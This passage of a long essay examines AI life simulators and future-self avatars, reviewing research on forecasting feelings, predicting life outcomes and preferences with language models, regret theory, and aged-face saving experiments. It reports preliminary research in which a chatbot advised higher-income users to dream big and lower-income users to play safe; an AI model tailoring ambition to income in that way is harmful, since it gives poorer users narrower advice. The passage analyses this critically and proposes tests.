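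The participants, however, thought the profile would help more than the number. In National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, Gilbert says people find it hard to believe that a neighbour's experience could be more informative than their own best guess.

A simple calculation shows when they would be right to prefer their own guess. Suppose people's enjoyment of an experience varies with standard deviation σ, and the user has no reason to think she is unusual. The expected squared error from relying on the average report of n strangers is then:

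error = σ² (1 + 1/n)

The first part comes from her own difference from the average, and the second from the strangers' differences from it. Suppose her own forecasts typically miss by 18 points on a 100-point scale, a squared error of 324. If σ is 10, one stranger's report has an expected squared error of 200, so she should trust the stranger. If σ is 20, the expected squared error is 800, and averaging a hundred strangers' reports only reduces it to 404. She would then do better to trust herself, unless she could find people who resembled her in the ways that mattered.

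Students' reactions to five minutes with the same man probably vary less than their reactions to thirty years in medicine would. The 2009 experiments are therefore better evidence for asking doctors about ordinary parts of the job, such as a night shift, than for asking one doctor whether to become a doctor. A system that collected reports from many similar people could do better, but Villiger's question about whose lives should count would remain.

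An avatar that describes a medical career in the past tense has not lived that career, so its enthusiasm adds no new observation of how medicine feels. It sounds like the woman in the speed-date experiment who had already been on the date, but what it offers is closer to a detailed profile than to her rating.

An avatar that speaks as a user's future self, working as a doctor, may repeat some of what real doctors have said, but the user can't tell which statements come from doctors and which come from her own questionnaire. Doctors who write about their work may also not be typical. If people already give vivid descriptions too much weight compared with a stranger's plain report, they may well do the same with a description in their own voice. Developers could reduce the problem by having the avatar give real figures, such as how people who trained as doctors at the user's age rated an ordinary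 working day ten years later.

### Predicting how a life will go

A simulator also has to predict what will happen to the user, and sociologists have tested how well computers can do this. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes at the child's age of 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered each family from the child's birth to the age of nine and included nearly 13,000 variables.

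The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the data the teams had. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average, because √0.8 is about 0.89. The best models were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

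Lundberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, for which they interviewed 40 of the families in depth. They divide the error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

A model's prediction error has two parts. The first is the variation in outcomes among families who look identical in the data. Some of this variation comes from things the researchers didn't record, and some from later events, such as a death in the family when the child was twelve. The second part arises because the model has not learned the best possible prediction from its data. More powerful AI can reduce only the second part. Asking more questions can reduce the first, but each additional question makes it harder to learn the pattern from a limited number of families.

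The Challenge covered six years and a future-self avatar covers thirty, so a single detailed life story is very unlikely to come true. But the comparison is a little unfair to career simulators, because the teams had to predict how families' lives would differ without knowing any major decision the families would make. Someone who chooses medicine settles much about her training, hours and likely income. A simulator can predict that doctors will tend to earn more than teachers even if it can't predict which doctors will burn out.

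To compare two career options, the simulator also has to predict what would happen to the same woman in each, which the Challenge did not test. The data only show what happened to the people who chose each career. If unusually determined people go into medicine, their high incomes partly reflect their determination. A forecast that ignored this would attribute to medicine earnings that come from determination, which might also raise her income in engineering.

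### AI copies of individuals

A digital life model would need to simulate the user's mind as well as her circumstances. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues, was an early and influential attempt to simulate people's minds. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to a long social survey. Its predictions were right about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the researchers put the model's accuracy at 85% of the people's own consistency.

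In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of members of a US panel from each person's answers to about 500 questions. They then compared the twins with the real people across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to help predict a particular person's exact answer.

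The two results are closer than they look because they measure different things. Suppose 80% of people prefer a secure job to a risky one. A model that predicts "secure" for everyone will be right 80% of the time, but it can't identify anyone who prefers risk, and its answers have no correlation with people's actual preferences. A person who asks a simulator for help with a hard choice needs to know whether she is in the other 20%. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a simulator might work worst for people with the least access to other advice.

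### Predicting which life people would choose

The most relevant recent test is in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed Americans pairs of short biographies of fictional people, from birth to death, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. One biography follows a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. A research assistant wrote the 28 basic stories before language models were in wide use. The researchers then randomly varied details such as the person's income, the hardships of their job and their age at death (60 to 90).

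Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and told it to answer as an adult American. They had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training. They tested it both with and without time to reason before answering.

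The table shows how well different sources predict a randomly selected person's choice. Each life in a pair was about equally likely to be chosen, so the rate of agreement can be calculated from the correlation. The last row is calculated from the researchers' estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the person's choice | Approximate agreement |
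|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| A model that always knew what most people prefer | 0.39 | 69% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 0.49 | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of the person's own stable preference | 0.70 | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its answers were more consistent and partly because they usually matched what most Americans want. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of the pairs when it answered immediately and in 92% when it reasoned first.

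The gap between 0.39 and 0.70 matters more for a personal simulator. GPT-5.4 was already close to the limit for a model that knows only what most people prefer, so a newer model that understands the average American better would gain very little. Further improvement would have to come from knowing how the user differs from other people. The researchers gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about matters such as money, work and risk, but neither step meaningfully improved the results. They write that predicting specific individuals' preferences is beyond what they can establish.

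The model also had to weigh a longer life against income. When it answered immediately, it valued longevity relative to income about 45% more highly than people did, though this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did. The version that reasoned first was better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing this trade-off. In the weighted model, such a system could often name the right option while misdescribing what the user cares about.

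People's choices also depended to some extent on which story they saw first. The version of GPT-5.4 that answered immediately had an order bias about five times as strong, in the opposite direction. A simulator that used a model to compare two careers would need to run the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

### Predicting a choice and predicting a feeling

GPT-5.4 predicted which biography people would choose, but nobody in this experiment lived either life. People choose partly by forecasting how each life would feel, so a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce any mistakes in those forecasts. For example, assistant professors in Texas predicted an average happiness of 3.42 out of 7 if they failed to get tenure, but the seven people who had recently failed to get it averaged 4.71.

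Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying they can't yet be sure whether the model has captured what people prefer or copied biases that look like preferences. They suggest testing it on decisions where researchers already know the best answer and how people tend to get it wrong.

A life simulator needs data on people's choices to predict which career a user is likely to choose, and reports from people in that career to predict how an ordinary day in it is likely to feel. The second kind of prediction is the one that could correct her own forecasts. Developers could test it by recording the user's prediction and the system's before she starts a new job, then asking her how she feels on randomly chosen days over the following year. If the system's predictions were not closer than hers, developers would have no grounds for presenting it as a better guide to her feelings.

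### Bolder advice for richer users

A chatbot may adjust its advice to what it knows about a person even when it can't predict much about her. Science News reports on preliminary research that Adrian Camilleri, a behavioural scientist at the University of Technology Sydney, published in March 2026. A chatbot gave advice to hypothetical people with different incomes. It encouraged those with higher incomes to dream big and think about long-term benefits, and advised those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and focus on short-term stability.

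People often discuss decisions with friends who think as they do, and Camilleri also thinks a chatbot could help by suggesting unusual options or challenging their assumptions. But a chatbot that gives bolder advice to people at some income levels than at others would offer this benefit unevenly.

Some difference in advice may be reasonable, because a person with no savings has more to lose if a new business fails. A difference is harder to justify if the chatbot treats a low income as evidence of what someone wants or is able to do. A young woman from a poor family might then meet an older self with a modest, secure job, while a richer woman with the same grades and ambitions meets an older self who is a surgeon. Neither would know what the other had seen, but developers could look for this by changing only the income in a user's profile and comparing the futures that the system generates.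 Where the futures differed, they could check whether the difference reflected real costs, such as tuition fees and the risk of debt, or only an assumption about what people from poor families usually achieve.

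## How anticipated regret changes choices

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if the option they reject turns out better. The woman choosing between medicine and engineering could change her mind without learning anything new about pay, hours or an ordinary working day. She might start to wonder how she would feel in thirty years if the career she turned down had been the better one. A simulator can affect anticipated regret more directly than most advisers can, because it shows people the life they decide against.

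### Regret theory

In standard theories of choice under uncertainty, an outcome's value depends on what it contains, such as a sum of money. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, argued that people also care about regret, the pain they may feel on learning after a decision that another option would have been better. Giving up money to avoid regret will look irrational to an observer who counts only the money. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year.

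Regret theory subtracts a cost from an outcome whenever the rejected option would have done better. In a simple version, the value of option a when the alternative is b is:

V(a) = Σₛ p(s) [xₐ(s) − r · max(0, x_b(s) − xₐ(s))]

Here s is a way things might turn out, and p(s) is its probability. In that case, options a and b would bring xₐ(s) and x_b(s). If b would have brought more than a, the difference is the shortfall, and r is the regret that each point of shortfall causes. Loomes and Sugden also allowed for rejoicing, the extra pleasure of learning that the rejected option would have been worse, but this version omits it.

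In an invented example, regret subtracts half the shortfall from the value of a result, so r is 0.5. A person can have 50 points for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of 100 or 10. The gamble brings 55 on average. But if she takes it, she knows she could have had 50, so a result of 10 leaves her 40 short and regret subtracts another 20. That happens half the time, so regret lowers the gamble's average value by 10, to 45.

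The value of the sure option depends on whether she will find out how the gamble would have gone. If she won't, she has nothing definite to regret, and the sure option is worth 50. If she will, then half the time she learns that the gamble would have given her 100, which is 50 more than she got. Her regret then takes away 25, or 12.5 on average, so the sure option is worth only 37.5.

| | Gamble's result stays unknown if refused | Gamble's result shown either way |
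|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble | 45 | 45 |
| Value of the sure 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Option chosen | Sure 50 | Gamble |

She chooses differently in the two cases although the payoffs and probabilities are the same.

In this example, showing the person the rejected result removes a distortion from her choice. Without regret, she would take the gamble, because it has the higher average. Regret kept her away from it only because the gamble could lead to a painful comparison and the sure option could not. Once she expects to see both results whatever she does, she can regret either choice. If regret is proportional to the shortfall, the gap in value between the options is then 1 + r times the gap between their averages (1.5 × 5 = 7.5), so regret can't change which option comes first.

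Loomes and Sugden assumed, however, that regret grows more than proportionally with the shortfall. Suppose a person can keep 20 points or exchange them for a one-in-ten chance of 120, and regret subtracts the square of the shortfall divided by 50. The gamble yields 12 points on average. If she refuses it and never learns the result, she has 20. If she will learn the result, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding out that she missed 100 points, which subtracts 200. This reduces the value of refusing by 20 on average, to zero. Taking the gamble is worth 4.8, which is the average of 12 minus a nine-in-ten chance of losing 8 to regret over the 20 points she gave up. She therefore takes a bad gamble to avoid a small chance of learning that she missed a large prize.

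### Choosing when the other result will be known

In *Consequences of regret aversion*, Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) tested whether people make choices to avoid regret. Participants chose between a riskier and a safer gamble that they found about equally attractive, knowing they would learn the result of the one they chose. Some expected to learn the risky gamble's result whatever they chose. They could avoid comparing results by choosing the risky gamble, because the safe gamble's result would then stay hidden. Others expected to learn the safe gamble's result whatever they chose, so they could avoid comparison by choosing the safe one. Participants tended to choose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, so the wish to avoid regret led some people to take more risk and others to take less.

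The effect also appeared outside abstract gambles. In *Consequences of regret aversion 2*, Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997) studied investments and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. A proposer who will later learn the smallest share the other player would have accepted may regret having offered more, and can avoid that regret by risking a lower offer. In both settings, expecting to learn what they had passed up affected people's decisions and could make them take more risk. In a third experiment, people did learn what they had missed, which affected both their regret and their next decision.

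Inman and Zeelenberg found the same pattern in consumer choices. More people chose the risky product when they expected to learn how it had performed, and fewer did when they expected to learn how the safer one had performed. The effect was larger when switching afterwards would cost more. This is relevant to careers because a doctor who becomes an engineer at 40 must pay for retraining and give up years of income.

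People face a similar choice in a Dutch lottery. In the Postcode Lottery, each player's number is based on her postcode, so a woman who didn't buy a ticket can still find out that she would have won, probably from neighbours who bought one. She can't find this out in the Dutch State Lottery, because a person who buys no ticket has no number to check. Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters compared the two lotteries in 2004 and found that the regret people expected to feel helped to explain whether they meant to play the Postcode Lottery, but not whether they meant to play the State Lottery. Surveys like this can't rule out that other differences between the lotteries explain the result, but it is consistent with the laboratory experiments, where the researchers assigned the information at random.

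Some health programmes now use this effect. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) describes "regret lotteries", in which people who never signed up still learn whether they would have won a prize. Employers and doctors have used variants to encourage staff to complete health assessments and patients to lose weight. They have also used them, with some success, to encourage people to take their medication.

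People who make large decisions usually never learn how the life they didn't choose would have gone. An engineer doesn't find out how she would have done in medicine, just as the person who refused the gamble never saw its result. A simulator changes this by giving a person a detailed account of the other life, with a face and a voice, before she decides.

But this account is still a hypothesis. The participants in the gamble experiments expected to learn what had actually happened, whereas a simulation can't show her how medicine would have gone for her. If she keeps this in mind, the avatar may add little to the regret she expects. If she treats the simulated life as the one she would have had, the effect could be larger than that of accurate information, at least when the avatars' lives all turn out well, as they do in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' work. Suppose the simulator in the first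 example always shows the gamble paying 100. Someone who chooses the sure option then expects to be 50 short every time, which lowers its value to 25, from 37.5 when she expected to learn the true outcome.

Showing a success for every option could cancel some of this effect, since someone choosing between medicine and engineering would then regret missing a happy life in whichever career she rejected. It would not if one success were much more impressive than the other, or if she talked at length to only one avatar. A surgeon who saves a child makes a more painful comparison than an engineer who retires comfortably. If large shortfalls hurt disproportionately, showing the more spectacular career makes her more likely to choose it, even when it is a poor bet.

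### Do people who expect regret act on it?

Most of the evidence on regret in consequential decisions comes from health. Brewer and colleagues combined 81 studies, with 45,618 participants in total, on behaviors such as vaccination, cancer screening, exercise and unsafe driving. They separated regret about acting, such as having a flu jab and suffering side effects, from regret about not acting, such as skipping the jab and catching flu. People who expected to regret not acting were more likely to intend to act (correlation 0.52) and to do it (0.29). People who expected to regret acting were less likely to intend to act (−0.45) and to do it (−0.28).

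A correlation of 0.29 is moderate. In a group where half expected strong regret and half were later vaccinated, it would mean that about 65% of those who expected strong regret had the vaccine, compared with about 35% of the others. Sandberg and Conner (2008), in *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour*, had earlier reached almost the same figures from a smaller set of studies. Expected regret also predicted people's intentions better than how likely or how serious they thought the illness was. In the studies that measured both regret and perceived likelihood, the correlation with intentions was 0.47 for regret and 0.15 for perceived likelihood.

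Anticipated regret about acting was less strongly linked to intentions when the possible harm was more than a year away. The delay made no clear difference for regret about not acting. If the same is true of careers, which these studies did not cover, a thirty-year simulation would affect people mainly through the fear of having missed something. Brewer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that over long periods people regret what they failed to do more than what they did. An avatar who took the adventurous path could easily arouse the fear of missing something in a person inclined to stay where she is.

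These correlations don't show that expected regret causes the behaviour. A woman who already wants a vaccine will expect to regret missing it, so her expected regret may reflect what she wants rather than cause it. Most of the studies measured expected regret and intentions at the same time. Some followed people over time and found that expected regret came before the behaviour, but wanting the vaccine could have come before both. Testing for causation requires an experiment that prompts some people to think about regret, leaves others alone and compares how many in each group act.

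### Asking people to imagine regret

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Anticipated regret and time perspective*, Richard, van der Pligt and de Vries (1996) asked some participants how they felt about unsafe sex and others how they would feel afterwards. The researchers expected the second question to bring more regret and other negative feelings to mind, and to lead to safer behaviour. According to the summary in *Increasing organ donation via anticipated regret* (O'Carroll, Ferguson and colleagues, 2012), participants who had imagined their later feelings reported more condom use over the next five months.

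The groups differed only in the point in time they were asked to think about, and nobody told them anything about infection or pregnancy. But the researchers relied on participants' own reports, and someone who has described how bad she would feel about unsafe sex may be reluctant to admit later that she had it.

Official records avoid that problem, and studies that use them have less impressive results. *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland*, the plan for a trial of bowel screening, describes an experiment in which Sandberg and Conner invited women for cervical screening. One group received only the invitation, a second also received a questionnaire about screening, and a third received the invitation and the same questionnaire with two added questions about whether they would regret not attending. Attendance was 21% in the first group and 26%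 in each of the other two. Sending a questionnaire seemed to help, but adding the regret questions did not raise attendance further.

Among women who completed and returned the questionnaire, attendance was 44% without the regret questions and 65% with them. An effect this large is hard to reconcile with the overall figures. If three in ten women had returned the questionnaire, a real rise of 21 percentage points among them would have added about six points to attendance in the whole group. More likely, women who were willing to answer questions about regretting a missed appointment were already more inclined to attend.

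The most demanding test concerned organ donation. O'Carroll and other researchers first ran a small online pilot in which some people's questionnaires included questions about regret. A month later, 21.8% of those people said they had registered as donors, compared with 7.9% of people whose questionnaires were the same except for the regret questions. O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues then posted questionnaires to 14,509 randomly selected adults in Scotland for *Anticipated Regret and Organ Donor Registration* (2016). Six months later, staff who didn't know who had received which questionnaire searched the national donor register. The table covers the 9,208 eligible people who were not already donors.

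| Questions in the envelope | People | Registered within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details and experience of donation only | 2,330 | 6.39% |
| Also feelings about donation and intention to register | 2,257 | 5.27% |
| Also general attitude, other people's views and sense of control | 2,313 | 5.40% |
| Also two questions about regret | 2,308 | 4.51% |

People who received the regret questions registered as donors less often than those who received only the short survey. O'Carroll and colleagues suspect that the longer questionnaires put people off by raising unpleasant ideas. The questionnaires asked, for example, whether donation was disgusting and whether doctors might try less hard to save a registered donor. People who received only the short survey may never have thought of these objections.

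That explanation applies to the gap between the shortest and longest questionnaires. The fairest test of the regret questions themselves compares the last two rows, because both groups received all the unpleasant items. The difference between these groups was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the numbers of people who registered puts the effect of the regret questions between about 2.1 percentage points fewer registrations and about 0.4 points more. The trial therefore doesn't show that asking about regret does harm, but it rules out a benefit close to the pilot's 14 points.

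One reason is that only 191 of the 2,308 people who were sent the regret questions (about 8%) answered all the relevant items. Even if answering had raised their chance of registering by ten percentage points, the rate for the whole group would have risen by only 0.8 points. A conversation with an avatar would reach its users much more reliably than a letter, which people may throw away. But among people who completed the questionnaires, those asked about regret were no more likely to register (37%) than those who weren't (40%).

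The same trial reproduced the usual correlation between expected regret and action. Of the people who answered the regret questions, half of those who expected stronger regret registered, compared with 15% of those who expected less. But asking about regret did not make people more likely to register. Developers of a simulator could easily misread a similar pattern. If users who talk about regret with their avatar later follow its path more often, they may already have been leaning that way.

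Regret prompts can also fail because people notice them. A postal questionnaire that included regret questions among others led people to register to give blood 8.6% more often over six months. When the same researchers later asked about regret in isolation, the questions made no additional difference, and the researchers wondered whether donors had resisted them as an emotional appeal. Brewer and colleagues worried about the same reaction when they designed materials on HPV vaccination, so they quoted a local parent who said she would feel awful if her children got sick because she hadn't had them vaccinated. Reporting somebody else's regret is less obvious than asking about the reader's own. A simulated older self who regrets a missed chance works in much the same way, and is harder to dismiss than a stranger.

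A more recent study of flu vaccination, *Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques* (2025), asked some participants to rate their expected regret on a scale and others to answer an open question about it. Of those who answered the open question, 92.1% expressed some regret. A chatbot can ask every user such a question and follow up on the answer, so it could easily get people to describe regret, though they might never feel what they describe.

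### Overestimating regret

*Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson, 2004) compared the regret people expected with the regret they felt. Most people think a near miss will hurt more than a clear loss. In one study, students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. In three others, subway passengers overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after narrowly missing a train than after missing it by a wide margin. Passengers who had actually missed a train narrowly reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a wide margin.

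Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues argue that people feel less regret than they expect because they are good at avoiding self-blame. A passenger may expect to blame herself if she misses a train because she stopped to buy a newspaper, but after missing it she may decide that the ticket barrier was badly placed. They conclude that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance" that they don't need.

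In the first worked example, insuring against regret can leave the person worse off. Suppose she expects regret to reduce the value of a bad result by half the shortfall, but it will really reduce it by a tenth. If she won't see the gamble's result after refusing it, she chooses the sure option, worth 50, because she thinks the gamble is worth 45. With her actual regret, the gamble would be worth 53. In the second example, she would see the result even if she refused. If her real regret is a tenth of what she expects, refusing is worth 18 and gambling about 11.3, yet she gambles to avoid the regret she expects from refusing. Overestimating regret can therefore make her too cautious in one situation and too reckless in another.

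Missing a train is a small matter, and other research has found more mixed results. In the first of two studies in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who had made reasonably high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. In the second, students who got better marks than expected felt less joy than they had predicted and slightly more regret, though the difference in regret was marginal. Students who did well had little to regret, so this is weak evidence that people underestimate serious regret, but it does show that the error varies by setting.

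None of these studies lasted thirty years, either. Excuses that ease regret over a missed train may not help someone who never had the children she wanted. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues did not test regrets of that kind.

### A reminder or added pressure

There is a good case for prompting people to think about regret when they care about their later feelings but are about to ignore them. Someone deciding whether to have unsafe sex may be thinking only about the moment, though she knows how she will feel the next morning. The prompt that Richard and colleagues used reminded such people of a consequence they already knew and cared about, without giving them anything new to value.

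Expected regret can also give a person evidence about her own preferences. If she imagines life as an engineer and is bothered that she never treated a patient, but the thought of never having built a bridge does not bother her, she may have learned that medicine matters more to her than she had realised. This can be good evidence even if she would get over the regret within a month. Bell suggested that a theory that includes regret might guide decisions better than one that does not.

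Critics can reply that advice based on regret is only as good as the forecast of that regret. In the weighted model of choice, avoiding regret can be one criterion. A prompt may then change the score (how much regret the person expects from each option) or the weight (how much she cares about avoiding it). The work on near misses suggests that many people overestimate how much regret they will feel even before any avatar speaks. A conversation in which an older self keeps returning to the option it passed up could raise both the score and the weight.

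The test with stipulated outcomes can distinguish a change in how much a user cares about avoiding regret from a change in how much regret she expects, if it also fixes the amount of regret in each life. One life might include a pang of regret about once a year but be better in every other respect, while the other is a little worse but includes no regret. A user who picks the first life before the session and the second afterwards has come to care more about avoiding regret. If the session has changed only how much regret she expects from engineering, researchers could check that forecast against the reports of real engineers.

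The effect of a regret prompt also depends greatly on whether it covers both options. The two questions in the organ-donor trial asked only about regretting not registering, which suited researchers who wanted more donors. A career simulator has no such reason to ask about only one option. Brewer and colleagues recommend measuring regret about acting and regret about not acting separately. A simulator could do the same by asking the user how she would feel as an engineer if medicine would have suited her better, and how she would feel as a doctor if engineering would have. A system that asks only one of these questions favours the option it presents as the missed chance.

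Even a balanced simulator might make regret more common. Gilbert argued in a talk that people predict how much they will enjoy an experience by comparing it with its alternatives, but tend not to think about the alternatives once they are having it (Medical Xpress, 2008). This would protect an engineer from regret, because she wouldn't usually think about the doctor she might have been. But she may find it harder not to think about that alternative if she has met a simulation of herself as a doctor, with her own face and childhood memories, and can call it up again after a bad day at work.

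The simulation might also help her, since people expect less regret about decisions they can justify, and she could tell herself that she had looked carefully at both lives. To find out which effect is larger, developers could randomly assign users to meet an avatar for each option or to read a plain summary of the same facts. A year later, they could ask both groups how often they think about the option they rejected and how much they regret rejecting it. If the avatar group felt more regret, the simulation would have caused some of the regret it had led them to expect.

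## How imagined and filmed futures change choices

Long before people could talk to AI versions of their older selves, psychologists asked people to imagine a possible future, or showed them one in a picture or film, and recorded what they chose afterwards. The researchers controlled what each participant heard and saw, so it is easier to tell whether a choice changed because people learned new facts, made different predictions about how they would feel, or came to care about different things.

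### Imagining a future

In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter published an experiment with householders in Arizona who would soon be able to subscribe to cable television. Some householders heard about its advantages, such as saving the cost of a babysitter and spending more time at home. Others heard about the same advantages but had to imagine enjoying them. When cable later became available, about 20% of the first group and 47% of the second subscribed.

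Both groups learned the same facts about the option, but they may have differed in how likely they thought they were to enjoy its benefits. In other experiments in the series, people who imagined an event happening to them came to think it more likely. In the weighted model of choice, this changes the probabilities, p, without new evidence. Householders who pictured evenings in front of the television may have become too confident that they would have such evenings. They may also have predicted better how much they would enjoy them. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask subscribers a year later whether they used the service as much as they had expected. The gap of 27 percentage points is also very large for such a small change of wording, and one experiment with one product is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

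Imagination can also make people like something for reasons unrelated to the thing itself. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations* (Benoit, Paulus and Schacter, 2019), participants listed people and places they knew and rated how much they liked each one from 1 to 9. For each participant, the researchers chose 28 places that the participant felt neutral or nearly neutral about. They randomly paired half of these places with people the participant liked very much and half with people the participant disliked. Participants lay in a brain scanner and imagined meeting each person at the paired place, three times for each pair. Then they rated the people and places again.

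Participants' liking rose more for places where they had imagined meeting someone they liked than for places where they had imagined meeting someone they disliked. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations among the 18 people whose scans were usable, and 0.69 in a second study of 30 people, whose plan the researchers had published in advance. In the first study the liked people were also more familiar than the disliked ones, but the researchers matched the two groups for familiarity in the second study and found the same pattern.

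Participants learned nothing about the places, and none of the meetings happened. Benoit and colleagues conclude that some of the liking for the person had transferred to the place. They warn that exaggerated simulations could leave people with a distorted picture of their surroundings. But the participants gave their second ratings straight after the task and never had to choose between places. Liking also rose a little for places paired with disliked people, perhaps because thinking about any place makes it more appealing. The researchers couldn't check this because they hadn't paired any places with neutral people.

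The same thing could happen with a simulated career. If a user's memories of medicine include coffee with a partner she loves, and her memories of engineering are about colleagues, she may come to like medicine more because of the partner. Developers could prevent this by putting the same people in both lives.

Imagining one's own future in detail also tends to make people more patient. According to *It will be worth it, in the end*, a review of research on choices between present and future benefits, the effect is about as large for health-related choices, such as overeating, as for choices between sums of money. In one study, people who had imagined future events ate fewer calories in a food court. Much of the other evidence comes from laboratory tasks.

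### Seeing one's own face

Sun Joo Ahn and Jeremy Bailenson reported in 2011 that people who saw themselves pictured with a brand came to prefer it. A shopper learns nothing about a product's quality from a picture of herself with it, so better information probably doesn't explain the preference. In an earlier experiment by Bailenson and Jesse Fox, people saw virtual versions of themselves lose weight when they exercised and gain weight when they didn't. They were more likely than a control group to exercise afterwards. The viewers could learn from this that exercise affects weight, but most of them must have known it already.

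Fox and Bailenson then worked with Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues on *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), which tested whether people save more after seeing themselves as old. Fifty participants, mostly students, put on a virtual-reality headset and looked into a virtual mirror, where half saw their present face and half saw it aged to about 70. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 between a present for someone special, a retirement fund, a fun occasion and a checking account. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into the retirement fund, while the others put in $80. The difference was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction.

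A second study tested whether any old face might have reminded people of retirement by showing 21 participants either their own aged face or another participant's. They then completed tasks they believed were part of someone else's research. Those who had seen their own aged face were more willing to wait for money, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the sample was very small.

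One of the tasks used a standard formula for the present value of a future reward:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay in years, and k measures impatience. With k at 0.2, $90,000 in 40 years is worth $10,000 now. If k falls to 0.15, the same $90,000 is worth about $12,860 now, and someone who would have taken $11,000 today will wait instead. But k doesn't show why she is willing to wait. She may care more about her older self (a change in the weights) or have a better idea of how much that self will need the money (a change in the scores).

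Hershfield and colleagues favour an explanation based on how close people feel to their future selves. According to *Looking Back From the Future*, people in one of the studies who saw an aged image rated themselves 1.1 points more similar to their future self, on a 7-point scale, and this statistically accounted for their higher saving. The image seems to have made people give more weight to their future selves, but the researchers also quote Derek Parfit, who thought that neglect of the future self might come from "some failure of imagination, or some false belief". If a student already cares about her old age but has never pictured it, the image may help her act on a preference she already has. Researchers could have tested this by asking participants, before and after they saw the image, how they expected a poor retirement to feel.

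In a later online study, participants used a slider to choose how much of their salary to save. One group saw an older version of their face, which smiled as saving increased, while the other saw their present face, which smiled as saving decreased. Both groups saw how each setting would affect their income now and in retirement, so a difference between them could not come from those figures. However, the comparison combines a push towards saving in one group with a push away from it in the other. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that working-age adults who saw the older face chose to save about 33% more of their pay.

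Outside the laboratory, the effects are much smaller. In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) worked with a pension provider in Mexico and all 48,853 of its clients who used a particular savings app. For a month, half received messages inviting them to take a selfie and see themselves about 20 years older, followed by a question about how much they wanted to save so that this person could live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save.

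The researchers had named two main outcomes in advance: signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution. Neither changed significantly. They later added a third outcome, one-time contributions, which 412 people (1.7%) made in the selfie group and 355 (1.5%) made in the control group. By a rough calculation from these numbers, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to just under half a percentage point, and one modest result among three outcomes may be luck. Only 28% of the selfie group took a selfie. If the pictures caused the whole difference, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw them contributed because of them.

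The trial is weak evidence that an aged face changes what people want, but the programme could still be worth running because an extra image costs almost nothing. Robalino and colleagues estimate that it would generate about 470 pesos of saving for each peso spent, if the uncertain difference is real.

A smaller field experiment, *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, divided 415 customers of an investment firm into three groups. One read nothing about the future self, another read a text about it, and the third read the text and saw a picture of themselves made to look older. The messages about the future self strengthened customers' intentions to save, but had only a modest, short-term effect on how much they invested.

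Aged images can also make people feel less close to their future selves. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, showed 203 workers in Hong Kong either aged or current photographs of themselves. Those who saw the aged photographs felt more negative about their future selves, which in turn made them feel less close to them. Someone who dislikes how she looks in an aged photograph may be less inclined to listen to her future self or provide for her.

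### Films of a future illness

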